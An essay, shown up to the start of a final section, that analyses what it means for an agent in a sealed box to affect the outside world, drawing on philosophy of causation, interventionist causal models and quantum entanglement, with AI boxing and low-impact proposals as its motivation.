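# What it means for an agent to affect things outside a sealed system

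## The question and the ideas it needs

An agent influences something when its actions make a difference to that thing. A *sealed system* is one whose builders intend it to have no influence beyond a stated boundary, except through channels they deliberately leave open. Philosophers discuss influence under the heading of causation, and physicists rely on nearly isolated systems when they test a law. Researchers in AI safety need both ideas, because some of their proposals would confine an AI system to a box with one narrow output, and others would have it carry out a task while disturbing as little else as possible. All of these uses assume that "it affected something outside" has a definite meaning. That assumption is less secure than it looks, because an agent in a sealed box is still a physical object.

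A computer sits in a thick, closed steel box. It runs on a battery and has no cable or antenna. At noon the program inside chooses between sorting a long list and factoring a large number. Both computations take an hour and drain the battery by the same amount, and nobody will ever open the box to read the answer. The *boundary* divides the world's variables into those in the system and those outside it. Here it runs along the outer surface of the steel. If the program chooses sorting, what would make it true that this choice affected anything outside?

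The two computations switch different transistors at different moments, and every switch moves electrons and warms a spot on the chip. Steel can contain the answer to a sorting problem far more easily than it can contain these physical effects, so the choice of computation could affect things outside even if the result never gets out.

### Four difficulties

The box is entangled with its surroundings. Air molecules strike the steel and light bounces off it, and in quantum theory such contacts generally leave the box and the air in a joint state that nobody can split into a state of the box and a state of the air. Clifton and Halvorson start from a similar puzzle in *Entanglement and Open Systems in Algebraic Quantum Field Theory*. According to standard textbooks, it is difficult to isolate a quantum field in one region from what lies outside. Yet an axiom of the same theory guarantees that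 an ordinary measurement elsewhere, too far away for light to arrive in time, cannot change the average results of measurements inside the region. Clifton and Halvorson answer that the field is open to entanglement. This does not settle whether being open to entanglement counts as being affected.

The two computations warm the steel in slightly different patterns, so air molecules leave its surface at slightly different speeds. Weather is chaotic, which means that small differences in it soon become large ones. *low impact*, an essay on designing an AI agent that avoids large side effects, gives the familiar example of a butterfly whose wingbeat leads to a hurricane on the far side of the world a year later. Choosing between sorting and factoring could perhaps lead to a storm in the same way, though nobody could ever trace it back to the box.

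A metal case stops radio waves, but no known material blocks gravity. The essay points out that when someone twitches a thumb, the moving atoms eventually exert infinitesimal forces on atoms across the galaxy. The electrons in a switching transistor do the same. If such forces count as effects, every choice made in the box affects everything in its future light cone, the region of space and time that a light signal from the box could reach.

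The agent is also part of the world it acts on, so its choice has causes, and those causes can also have effects outside the system. If an engineer configured the program that morning to favour sorting and then emailed a colleague to say so, the program's choice at noon matches an email outside the box, though it did not cause the email. Such a match can occur even when the choice is called "free". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who watches the air pressure and freely sets a barometer's dial to agree with it. The dial still matches the weather but does not affect it.

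### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

Two events are positively *correlated* when they occur together more often than they would if they had nothing to do with each other:

$$p(A \cap B) > p(A)\,p(B).$$

A falling barometer often precedes a storm. The two are correlated because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both, not because the barometer causes the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses this example to show how a common cause affects probabilities. Once we know whether the pressure has dropped, the barometer reading does not change the probability of a storm. If the pressure drops, a storm is equally likely whether the barometer falls or is faulty and does not move.

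In another example from that entry, two actors in a travelling troupe share tainted food on one night in ten. On such a night each falls seriously ill with probability 0.8, and on any other night with probability 0.1, so each is ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 2.9 per cent of nights (0.17 squared). They are in fact both ill on 7.3 per cent of nights, even though neither makes the other ill.

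To tell influence from correlation, experimenters reach in and change something. An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside the model, so that its usual causes no longer fix it. Someone tosses a coin, say, and pushes the mercury down by hand when it lands heads. Storms become no more frequent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents a causal model as a set of equations, one for each variable, which give its value in terms of its direct causes. An intervention on a variable $X$ strikes out the equation for $X$, writes $X = x$ in its place and leaves all the other equations alone. Pearl's notation for this is $do(X = x)$. With $X$ as the barometer reading and $Y$ as the storm, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the contrast this way:

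$$P(Y \mid X = x) \neq P(Y), \qquad P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y).$$

A low barometer reading is evidence of a storm, but not if someone intervened to produce it. An intervention on the box would override the engineer's configuration with a coin toss at noon. Her email would then match the computation only half the time, while the pattern of warmth on the steel would still follow it.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, such as "Had the computer factored the number, the storm would have come a day later". In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on such claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes his guiding idea that a cause makes a difference, which must be "a difference from what would have happened without it".

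To judge what the computer's choice causes, one should hold the past fixed until about the moment of the choice and let events run on from there. If the computer had chosen factoring, the engineer's email would still have said what it did. Common causes can mislead here as well, because one might reason that the engineer must have configured the computer for factoring and so would have written "factoring" in her email. Lewis called a counterfactual that runs from an event back to its causes *backtracking*, and he excluded such counterfactuals from judgements about causation.

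### States, entanglement and distance

A system is whatever part of the world we choose to describe, and its *state* is the full description of it at a moment. In classical mechanics, the state of a gas lists the position and momentum of every molecule. Nobody works with such a list. A weather forecaster tracks temperature, pressure and wind over wide areas instead. This is *coarse-graining*, which means describing the world by a limited set of large-scale variables and ignoring finer differences. Two afternoons can differ in the position of every air molecule and still have the same description in the forecaster's variables. Coarse-graining lets us ignore the change in a steel wall that is imperceptibly warmer, but it does not by itself let us ignore the storm, because a storm shows up in the large-scale variables too.

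A quantum state gives the probabilities of measurement outcomes, and two quantum systems can share a state of a kind that classical mechanics lacks. Take two particles, each with a property that comes out as 0 or 1 when someone measures it, and prepare them in the joint state

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|00\rangle + |11\rangle\big),$$

which is an equal superposition of "both 0" and "both 1". Each particle gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the two results always agree.

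Someone could get the same results by secretly tossing a coin and preparing both particles as 0 or both as 1, depending on how it lands. But if we measure both particles in a suitable second way, incompatible with the first, the superposed pair still agrees every time, while the pair prepared by coin toss agrees only half the time. The superposed pair is *entangled*, meaning that its joint state can't be described as a separate state for each particle or as a random mixture of such pairs of states.

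Erwin Schrödinger coined the term "entanglement" in 1935. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Entanglement and Information* recounts his observation that someone can have the best possible knowledge of a whole without having the best possible knowledge of its parts, even when the parts are far apart. In 1964, John Bell added that measurements on entangled pairs can show correlations that no ordinary common cause, such as the tainted food, could produce. Quantum theory also implies that no one can send a message using the correlations alone, so entanglement does not fit neatly with either barometers or influences.

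The *reduced state* of a particle is the quantum state of that particle alone, found by averaging over everything else. It fixes the statistics of every possible measurement on that particle. In the example, measuring any property of either particle gives a result as random as a fair coin toss. Clifton and Halvorson use a toy universe of two particles, with one as the object and the other as its environment. They measure the disorder of the object's reduced state by its entropy, which is zero when the pair is not entangled and rises to $\ln 2$, the maximum for a two-valued system, when the entanglement is complete. The box and the air around it are a vastly larger version of the same arrangement.

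To ask whether the choice at noon made a difference outside, one needs some way to say how different two states are. *Trace distance* measures how well one can tell two states or two probability distributions apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For two distributions $P$ and $P'$ over the same outcomes, *Distributed Quantum Information Processing* (2025) gives it as half the sum of the absolute differences:

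$$D(P, P') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_x - P'_x|.$$

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time are therefore at a distance of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.5 - 0.6| + |0.5 - 0.4|\big) = 0.1.$$

The trace distance between two quantum states $\rho$ and $\sigma$ is $D(\rho,\sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}|\rho - \sigma|$, which is half the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of $\rho - \sigma$. A given measurement produces a probability distribution of outcomes for each state. According to *Lecture Notes on the Theory of Open Quantum Systems* (2019), the distance between these two distributions never exceeds the trace distance, and the best measurement reaches it.

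The number also determines a player's best chance of winning a guessing game, which *Equilibration and Typicality in Quantum Processes* (2021) uses to explain it. The player receives one of two states, each with equal probability, and may make a single measurement before naming the state. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, and the best strategy succeeds with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D)$. With the two coins, the best strategy is to toss once and say "biased" if the coin lands heads, which succeeds 55 per cent of the time.

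The trace distance depends on how much of the world one compares. For someone who holds both particles, the distance between the entangled pair and the pair prepared by a secret coin toss is 0.5, so the best guess about which pair they have is right three times in four. For someone who holds only one particle, the distance is 0 because the reduced states are identical.

### What a definition has to do

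A coherent definition of "the choice affected something outside" has to distinguish influence from mere correlation. We would need a very good argument to accept a definition that implies the computer's choice at noon affected the email the engineer sent that morning.

The definition also has to leave room for things that an agent does not influence. *low impact* shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that designers penalise an AI agent for every variable it affects, and that they define "affects" so broadly that the pull of a single electron counts. Every available action then carries the same maximal penalty, so the penalty has no effect on which action the agent chooses. The word "sealed" would also be useless, because no system would qualify. In a 1948 passage that Clifton and Halvorson quote, Albert Einstein similarly argued that physicists could not establish testable laws without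 systems that are at least nearly closed. A definition may meet this requirement with degrees of influence instead of a strict yes or no, provided that the degrees differ from one action to another.

Finally, a definition must specify what influence is relative to. The *baseline* is the alternative course of events with which we compare the actual one, and changing it can change the verdict. The heat that leaves the box when the computer sorts is almost the same as when it factors, but the steel is warmer than it would be if the computer had stayed switched off. Changing the boundary can also change the verdict, because the warm steel is inside the system if the boundary runs around the whole building. The choice of large-scale variables and the time at which we look matter too. A definition that uses probabilities must specify whether they belong to the physics or to somebody's beliefs.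 If these things are left open, two people can agree on every physical fact and still disagree about whether the box affected anything.

There are several kinds of answer. Some philosophers and physicists deny that the relation exists. They hold that fundamental physics contains states and laws that connect them, but no relation of "affecting". Interventionists hold that the choice at noon affects whatever would change if something from outside the model set that choice differently. Lewis and his followers compare the actual history, which includes the sorting, with a close alternative that includes the factoring, and look for differences outside the steel. Another proposal uses quantum theory to test whether the reduced state of everything outside the boundary depends on what happens inside, and uses trace distance to measure how much.

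## The case that physics contains no such relation

One response to the question about the box is to reject it. In *On the Notion of Cause* (1912), Bertrand Russell claimed that physicists had stopped looking for causes because "there are no such things", and called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". If he was right, no physical fact makes it true that the choice at noon affected anything.

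### The penny and the earthquake

Russell attacked the principle "same cause, same effect". A cause must be the kind of event that can happen again, or the principle would be uninformative. We therefore have to describe it loosely, and say that someone put a penny in a ticket machine without giving the temperature of the coin. Some time must also pass between cause and effect, because no two instants are next to each other, and something may interfere in that time. In Russell's example, an earthquake upsets the machine before the ticket comes out.

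So the penny does not guarantee the ticket. We could add the absence of earthquakes to the cause, and then the absence of anything else nearby that could jam the machine, but each addition makes the cause less likely to recur. A cause that includes the whole environment would guarantee the ticket, but it will almost certainly never recur.

Russell argued that physicists escape this trouble because they do not use the principle. For bodies that attract one another by gravity, they have equations that relate the acceleration of each body to the positions of all the others at the same instant. Anyone who knows every position and velocity at one time can in theory calculate them for any other time:

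$$S(t_2) = F_{t_2 - t_1}\big(S(t_1)\big).$$

Here $S(t)$ is the state of the whole system at time $t$, and $F$ is the rule, derived from the equations, for calculating the state at one time from the state at another. As Russell put it, "there is merely a formula", and no part of it corresponds to one event producing another.

### Everything within a light-hour

The size of the "whole system" depends on the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics*. Newtonian physics allows signals of any speed, so deriving a single later event would require the state of the entire universe. Relativity limits signals to the speed of light, so it is enough to know the state of every place from which light could reach the event in time.

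Suppose that a raindrop hits the engineer's window at one o'clock. To derive this from the state of the world at noon, one would need the state of everything within one light-hour of the window, which is a ball of radius

$$r = 299{,}792\ \text{km/s} \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \approx 1.08\ \text{billion km}.$$

Jupiter and the steel box are always inside that ball. If the box has a volume of one cubic metre, it takes up about one part in $5 \times 10^{36}$ of the ball's volume.

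To derive the raindrop, we have to include Jupiter, even though it has so little to do with rain in an office street. Something that left Jupiter at noon at close to the speed of light could reach the window before one o'clock and vaporise the drop, so we need to know that nothing like this set out. The empty space around Jupiter therefore enters the calculation in the same way as the rain cloud, and so does the chip in the box.

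Eagle (2007) makes the same point in *Pragmatic Causation* with a shooting. Slim fires at Bruce and kills him. The shot alone does not guarantee the death, because Sharon could have thrown herself in the way. A physical derivation of the death therefore has to include whatever Sharon was actually doing, along with the shot. Eagle concludes that physics gives us no way to separate the real causes from events that merely failed to interfere. We usually separate them by what matters to us, but the physical description of an event does not include how much it matters to anyone.

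A defender of causation can accept all this and reply that everything in the ball affects the raindrop, but we mention only the causes that interest us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply of this kind, in which physics reveals an immensely complex web of causes and people pick out a few of them. This may rescue causation, but it would also mean that no box is sealed, because every choice made inside one would affect everything that light could reach from there.

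### The past from the future

Russell's formula works just as well when $t_2$ is earlier than $t_1$. The future therefore "determines" the past in the same sense that the past determines the future, but we take influence to run only one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two perfectly elastic billiard balls that collide on a frictionless table. Newton's laws support the claim that if the balls had approached differently, they would have moved apart differently, and equally the claim that if they had moved apart differently, they must have approached differently.

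The same thing happens with the box if we take the complete state of the world at noon and replace sorting with factoring on the chip, leaving everything outside the steel exactly as it was. The difference spreads into the air and the weather when we run the equations forwards, and when we run them backwards we get a different morning from the one that took place. Russell accepted the general consequence, arguing that our present wishes depend on the past, so if they had been different, the past would have been different too. Nothing in these equations supports Lewis's exclusion of such backtracking.

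This argument seems weaker to me than the one about interference, and Eagle does not find it compelling either. The direction of causation could come from something other than the laws, such as the steady increase of entropy from an unusually orderly beginning. Also, a local event can guarantee a later one without the later one guaranteeing the earlier one. For example, a large enough dose of arsenic always kills, but we cannot infer arsenic from a death because there are many other ways to die.

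Experiments also indicate that some fundamental laws differ between the two directions of time. That does not answer Russell, because such laws can still let us calculate the past from the future. Entropy is a more promising source of the difference, but its increase depends on the universe's orderly beginning. That beginning is a starting condition rather than a law, so a sceptic can accept it and still maintain that the laws contain no relation of influence.

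### Causation as a folk science

John Norton's *Causation as Folk Science* (2003) updates the sceptic's case with a dilemma. The demand that a science be causal either restricts what the science may claim or doesn't. If it does, we need a restriction that every science satisfies, and Norton argues that all the candidates have failed. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but by the nineteenth century physicists had reluctantly accepted that gravity did so. Quantum theory then undermined the idea that causes determine their effects. On the standard approach, a radium-221 atom has a one-in-two chance of decaying within 30 seconds, and even a complete description of the universe doesn't settle whether it will. If the demand restricts nothing, calling a science causal praises it without adding anything to its claims.

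Norton also has an example from Newtonian physics. A small mass sits at rest on top of a dome whose surface has dropped by $h = (2/3g)\,r^{3/2}$ at a distance $r$ from the top, where $g$ is the strength of gravity. In suitable units, the mass obeys

$$\frac{d^2 r}{dt^2} = \sqrt{r}.$$

The mass can stay at $r = 0$ forever. It can also stay there until an arbitrary time $T$ and then, without anything setting it moving, slide off in any direction with $r = (t-T)^4/144$. This satisfies the equation of motion because differentiating $r$ twice gives $(t-T)^2/12$, which is $\sqrt{r}$.

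Critics reply that the force changes too abruptly at the top of the dome, and that Newtonian theory, properly understood, excludes such forces. Even if the example stands, it matters little for the box. It counts against the principle that every event has a cause, but the program's choice could still affect the steel if some other events had no cause.

Norton calls causation a *folk science*, a rough theory that works in favourable conditions, where better theories can justify its use. He does not want people to stop talking about causes. General relativity does not treat gravity as a force, but it explains why treating it as one works so well in the solar system. Heat behaves like a conserved fluid, which physicists once called caloric, as long as no process converts between heat and work. Norton holds that causes are real to the same degree as caloric or gravitational force. In later work,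 he says he does not dispute that things in the world connect in many ways.

A milder view than Russell's is that causation exists at a higher level but not in fundamental physics. PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism* calls this "neo-Russellianism". A neo-Russellian can agree that the chip warmed the steel, and denies only that a complete list of the fundamental laws would include any such relation. Russell himself was writing about causation much more favorably by 1948, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, though he still regarded the philosophers' idea of it as a primitive version of scientific law.

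### Effective strategies

Russell held that the laws of fundamental physics are incompatible with causation as we normally understand it. Hartry Field (2003), in *Causation in a Physical World*, contrasts this with an argument from ordinary science, where researchers who look for the causes of cancer seem unable to do without the notion of causation. Richard Corry (2006), in *Causal Realism and the Laws of Nature*, reports Field's suggestion that reconciling these two arguments is the central problem in the metaphysics of causation today.

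Nancy Cartwright (1979) makes the argument from ordinary science in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*. TIAA, a company that insured college teachers, had written to her that its policyholders live longer on average than customers of commercial insurers, but admitted that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. In her other example, French canal builders in Central America discovered that spraying oil on swamps stopped the spread of malaria but burying contaminated blankets did not. Cartwright argues that such facts hold whatever anyone believes or wants.

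Statistics alone do not reveal them. Suppose that smoking causes heart disease and exercise prevents it, but that 90 per cent of smokers exercise and only 10 per cent of non-smokers do. With some invented rates of heart disease, the result looks like this:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
| People who do not exercise | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 13% | 27.5% |

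Smoking makes things worse in both groups, and yet smokers as a whole have less heart disease. Cartwright's remedy is to hold the other causes fixed. If $K_1, K_2, \dots$ are the possible combinations of the other causes of a goal $G$, then $S$ is an effective strategy for $G$ when

$$\sum_j P(G \mid S, K_j)\,P(K_j) \;>\; \sum_j P(G \mid K_j)\,P(K_j).$$

If half the people in the example smoke, then half of them exercise. For smoking and heart disease, the left side comes to 25 per cent and the right side to 20.25 per cent, so smoking correctly counts as an effective strategy for getting heart disease.

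The formula works only if each $K_j$ covers all the other causes of the goal and nothing else. Cartwright shows why with the case of Berkeley's graduate school, which critics accused of discrimination because it rejected a larger share of women than of men. When statisticians compared men and women within each of its 85 departments, most of the difference disappeared, because women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. We accept this as a defence because we already know that applying to a crowded department causes rejection. Nobody would have accepted it if the difference had disappeared only when applicants were grouped by how well they roller-skated. Different groupings can give different answers, so we need causal knowledge to choose between them.

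For the box, reprogramming the chip at noon is an effective strategy for changing the pattern of warmth on the steel, but not for changing the engineer's email.

### What the reply proves

Cartwright concludes that there must be objective causal laws if it is an objective matter which strategies work. A sceptic can object that she has compared causal laws only with statistics. Russell's equations provide more than statistics, because they give a result for every possible starting state, including states that never occur. A being with unlimited computing power and a complete description of the swamp and its surroundings could calculate what would follow from the oil and from the blankets, and choose the oil without using the word "cause".

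On Russell's behalf, Eagle argues that if causes have to guarantee their effects, everyday causal reasoning is a poor guide to which strategies work, and anyone who had the full physical calculation would not need it. But he rejects the demand for a guarantee and keeps the notion of cause. "If Slim had not fired, Bruce would not have died" can be true even though Bruce would still have died if Sharon had shot him and Slim had not fired. This looser dependence is enough to guide action.

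The being with unlimited computing power also varies its own action, keeps the rest of the present state fixed and looks only at what comes later, though no equation requires this. That is already very close to asking what its action influences. Real agents cannot do the calculation, because nobody knows the state of everything within a light-hour, so they need a notion of influence that works with partial information.

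I think Cartwright's reply proves that agents need the notion of influence and that it refers to something outside their minds, because the oil stopped the malaria whatever the builders believed. It does not prove that influence appears in the fundamental laws. Influence could be real without appearing there, just as tea can be hot although no single molecule has a temperature.

### Why some boxes seal better

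The sceptic still has to explain a difference that any engineer can observe. If a cardboard box with a radio transmitter inside sits next to the steel one, and both boxes broadcast the answer to the sorting problem, a receiver in the next room picks up only the broadcast from the cardboard box. Yet both boxes are tiny parts of the data within a light-hour, and the fundamental laws single out neither.

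How well the box is sealed depends on how much its surroundings would differ if its contents were different. The size of a thing's contribution to the equations does not measure this. Jupiter, for example, pulls on an air molecule in that room dozens of times harder than a 50-kilogram box does from a metre away.

Russell gave part of an answer when he called a system *relatively isolated* if, within some margin of error, it behaves the same way whatever the state of the rest of the universe. Isolation in this sense is always isolation in some respect. The Earth is relatively isolated for falling bodies but not for tides, which depend on the Moon and the Sun. Russell was concerned with disturbances coming in, but we can reverse his definition and call a box well sealed if its surroundings behave in nearly the same way whatever happens inside. The steel box is then well sealed for radio but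 badly sealed for heat.

*The Physical Foundations of Causation* suggests making the comparison by using the laws to work out how much the effect differs between two situations whose causes are only approximately the same. For the box, we would take two complete states of the world at noon that differ only inside the steel, calculate what follows from each, and measure how much the surroundings then differ.

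This uses only states and laws, so a sceptic can accept it. But the sceptic must still justify the choice of baseline and the time at which to look, and explain why a difference in the calculated morning does not count at all. Such an account would effectively define influence, but without it the sceptic cannot explain why the receiver picks up one box and not the other.

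## Influence as response to an intervention from outside

To find out whether the steel box leaks, an engineer would change what the chip is doing and see whether an instrument outside the box responds, rather than compare two complete states of the world. The interventionist definition of influence generalises this test: $X$ influences $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, even if nobody carries it out.

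### Surgery on equations

A model with three variables shows how Pearl's $do$ operator, which replaces one equation and leaves the others alone, separates the chip from the email. Let $Z$ be the engineer's plan in the morning, $X$ the computation at noon and $Y$ the computation that her email names, with 1 for sorting and 0 for factoring. She is equally likely to plan either. Suppose that the chip departs from the plan one time in ten, and that the email misstates the plan one time in five. The equations are

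$$Z = U_Z, \qquad X = Z \oplus U_X, \qquad Y = Z \oplus U_Y.$$

The $U$s are independent random inputs, which equal 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the value of $Z$ flips whenever the input is 1.

If someone merely observes that the chip is sorting, the plan was to sort with probability 0.9. The probability that the email says "sorting" is then

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

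Without the observation it is 0.5, so the chip and the email are correlated. Now suppose that someone sets the chip to sort. The second equation becomes $X = 1$, which carries no information about the plan, and the other two stay as they were:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5.$$

Setting the chip to factor gives 0.5 as well. The computation is good evidence about the email but has no influence on it. If we add a variable $W$ for the pattern of warmth on the steel, with the equation $W = X$, the surgery leaves that equation in place, so the warmth changes with the chip.

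Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a lecture that forms the epilogue of his book *Causality*, uses the same surgery to answer Russell's point that the equations of physics run both ways. A multiplier doubles its input $a$ to give $b$, and an adder adds one to $b$ to give $c$:

$$b = 2a, \qquad c = b + 1.$$

If someone sets $b$ to 0, this removes the first equation and $c$ becomes 1. We can rewrite the two equations as $a = b/2$ and $b = c - 1$, but these describe a different machine, in which $c$ drives $b$ and $b$ drives $a$. Setting $b$ to 0 now removes the equation $b = c - 1$, so $a$ becomes 0 and $c$ can take any value. The two pairs of equations have the same solutions as long as nobody intervenes.

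So "A causes B" and "B causes A" describe different models, even when the models share all their solutions. The models differ in which equation belongs to which mechanism. This assumes that each mechanism is *autonomous*, meaning that someone could change it without changing the others. Passive observation may not reveal the right model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that two sets of equations can imply the same correlations among all measured variables but different results from an intervention.

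### Woodward's conditions

Pearl's surgery is an operation on a model, and it leaves open how anyone would bring the change about. The philosopher James Woodward describes the process itself. Ney (2016), in *Commentary for an Author-Meets-Critics Session on Causal Reasoning in Physics*, quotes his definition, on which $X$ is a "total cause" of $Y$ if and only if $Y$ changes under an intervention that changes $X$, with no other intervention going on. Suppose that a technician sets the chip according to a coin toss, and that $Y$ is the reading of a thermometer outside the box. Her action counts as an intervention on the chip with respect to the thermometer if it meets four conditions:

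1. It causes the chip to compute what it does.
2. It acts as a switch. While she is in control, the computation depends on her action alone and no longer on the engineer's configuration.
3. It reaches the thermometer only through the computation. She breaks this condition if she has to open the box and lets warm air out.
4. It is independent of anything else that affects the thermometer by another route. She breaks this condition if she chooses factoring whenever the room is hot.

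The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a drug trial that fails the third condition. An experimenter persuades patients to take a useless drug, and they recover because they expect to.

The conditions are stated in terms of causes, which looks circular. According to the encyclopedia entry, the definition cannot reduce influence to something else, but the circle is not vicious. To check whether the technician's action is an intervention, we need to know how it is related to the chip and to the thermometer's other causes, but not whether the chip influences the thermometer, which is what we want to find out. This is a fair defence for an experimenter, who always knows some causes already, but it will not persuade a sceptic who doubts that there are any.

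The second condition also raises a physical difficulty. In *Classical and Quantum Causal Interventions*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2018) examine what is needed to force a mechanical variable to a chosen value. To bring a drifting particle to rest, for example, one has to measure its momentum and then apply the right push against it. Measurement and control both obey thermodynamics, and Milburn and Shrapnel argue that this makes a perfect intervention impossible. A definition can still refer to a perfect intervention as a limit, as mechanics refers to a frictionless table, and setting a chip comes much closer to that limit than stopping a particle.

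### What happens when the model includes everything

In his lecture, Pearl imagines Russell objecting that there is only one world model, given by all the equations of physics together. Pearl agrees, and says that if the model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". The technician, her coin and the chip are then parts of a single solution to the equations, and nobody is outside the model to intervene. He says scientists avoid this by carving out a piece of the universe to study and treating the rest as background.

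Influence then exists only relative to a choice of what the model includes. To find out whether the box leaks, we need a model that includes some things outside the steel, such as the thermometer, and leaves out whatever sets the chip.

Pearl illustrates the choice with a drawing by Descartes of a hand, an eye and the light between them. The scene as a whole is a mass of particles and photons that obeys symmetric equations. If we single out the object the hand is moving, the hand causes a ray of light to change its angle. If we single out the brain, the ray causes the hand to move. Pearl concludes that how we divide the universe determines the direction of cause and effect.

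Other interventionists have had the same worry. Christopher Hitchcock's *What Russell Got Right* and Woodward's own *Causation with a Human Face*, both from 2007, question whether interventions make sense when the system is the whole universe. Ney describes both philosophers as seriously doubting that causal reasoning has a place in physics. Woodward's doubt is striking because the definition is his. But the doubt is about theories that cover the whole universe, and a model of a chip and a thermometer covers only a small part of it.

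### Frisch and Ney on fundamental physics

Mathias Frisch's book *Causal Reasoning in Physics* defends interventions even in the most general theories. Ney admires the book and reports three objections that Frisch considers, but finds his answers to the first two unconvincing.

The first objection is that an intervention would break a law. If the laws make the chip's state depend on its earlier state, then a process that cuts this dependence violates them. This is not a problem in biology or economics, where generalisations have exceptions anyway, but the laws of fundamental physics are supposed to be strict. Frisch has some sympathy for the idea that all physical laws have exceptions. Ney notes that many philosophers would regard accepting this as giving up on laws altogether.

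Frisch also offers a model with feedback, in which the intervener looks at the earlier state before deciding what to do. Her action fixes the new state, which still depends on the old one because she took it into account. Ney replies that the new state now depends on the old one only through the intervener. To show that the original direct link survives, Frisch would have to point to physical forces that are still acting, and anyone who can already identify those forces does not need interventions.

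His other suggestion is to allow *soft* interventions, which alter a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. Nudging a rolling cue ball, for example, breaks no law, and the ball's new path depends on both the nudge and where the ball was. Ney cites Frederick Eberhardt's warning that experimenters often can't tell whether a soft intervention has worked, because unobserved causes may still be acting. That is a good reason to prefer hard interventions in a laboratory, but a weaker objection to using soft ones in a definition of influence, which need not provide a way of detecting it.

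The objection has a simpler answer in the case of the box. The equation that ties the chip to the engineer's plan holds only as long as nobody interferes with the chip. It is not a law of physics, so the technician can override it while every atom in her hand and in the chip obeys physical law. The objection applies only to a model that already includes the technician, so the answer depends on whether the model leaves anything outside it.

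The second objection is that the universe has no outside from which anyone could intervene. Frisch appeals to Pearl's version of an intervention, which replaces one equation with another and does not specify where the change comes from. Ney finds this unclear. If replacing the equation is only a mathematical step, it changes our description but not the world, and if the original model was complete and correct, the altered model is false. If the intervention is instead a physical process inside the universe, the objection about broken laws returns.

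Ney is right that the altered model does not describe the actual world, but a counterfactual is not supposed to. Nobody can move the Moon to twice its present distance, yet Newton's theory implies that its tidal pull would fall to one eighth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an intervention is "possible" in the relevant sense if a well-supported theory describes it coherently and determines what would follow, even if no physical process could carry it out. On that reading, we can define an intervention without anything outside the universe, but we still need a rule for what to hold fixed when we change the Moon or the chip. The equations for the whole universe do not contain such a rule.

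The third objection is that the laws connect only complete states of the world, so they cannot trace a path from one small event to another. Here Frisch has a strong reply, which he takes from Sheldon Smith. In many theories one can write a field as a sum of contributions from separate disturbances:

$$\phi(x,t) = \int G(x,t;\,x',t')\, s(x',t')\, dx'\, dt'.$$

The source $s$ is the disturbance at place $x'$ and time $t'$. The *Green's function* $G$ gives the response at place $x$ and time $t$ to a unit disturbance at $x'$ and $t'$. If $s$ is the currents in the chip, the formula isolates the chip's contribution to the electromagnetic field in the next room. Ney accepts this and uses it to argue against interventionism. She asks why we need interventions if we can already learn what causes what from the Green's function.

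The equations permit more than one Green's function. In one, the field depends on earlier sources, and in another, on later ones, so something other than the equations has to select the first. Frisch discusses an example from John Earman, in which a radio tower broadcasts into deep space. We see waves spread out from towers but never see them converge on a tower from far away, though the equations allow both. Frisch holds that this difference is causal, or arises because waves arriving from distant regions are statistically independent of one another. Ney answers that if the laws allow converging waves, fundamental physics does not forbid them, and that a theory forbidding them would be a special science of the radiation we are likely to meet.

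Ney seems right that the asymmetry need not be part of the fundamental laws. Her claim that interventions are superfluous is less convincing, because the Green's function gives the effect of an intervention on the source. To use the formula, a physicist performs what Pearl calls surgery, setting $s$ without deriving it from the field equations and then calculating how the field responds.

### Leaving something out

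Myrvold's *Perspective Duality as a Physical Requirement* bases its account of influence on this practice. A variable is *exogenous* if we take its value as given, without applying the theory's laws to it. Whether a variable is exogenous depends on how we treat it in a particular investigation. Textbooks on planetary motion first treat the Sun as a fixed source of gravity and calculate a planet's path around it. They then include the Sun's position among the variables and solve for the motion of both bodies.

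Myrvold finds the effect of a current in an antenna by comparing a solution in which the current is always absent with one in which it is zero until someone switches it on. The effect is the difference between the two solutions. He proposes that a good fundamental theory must be able both to describe everything and to leave something out and treat it as exogenous, and that the two descriptions must be consistent with each other.

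Determinism makes this difficult. Suppose that Bob sends Alice one of two signals. Two complete histories with different signals must already have differed before Bob was born, just as changing the chip at noon also changes the morning. An early enough state determines both what he sends and what she receives, so it is hard to see how his choice could have affected her.

Myrvold answers that the two histories need to agree only approximately beforehand. A coin toss is so sensitive that two histories can match in every respect anyone could check until the coin is in the air, and then diverge. He quotes John Bell's example of a device whose output depends on whether the millionth decimal digit of some input is odd or even. The output does fix something about the past, but that digit is very unlikely to matter for anything else. If the technician's coin had landed the other way, something minute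 about the morning would also have been different, but we have no reason to think the wording of the email would have changed.

He also points out that physicists almost always work with open systems. Even with perfect insulation, they track only a tiny fraction of a system's variables, and the untracked ones act on the tracked ones as an environment would. A model of the chip that contains only voltages leaves out the jostling atoms of the silicon, so it has an outside even though everything it leaves out is within the steel.

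### The agent's point of view

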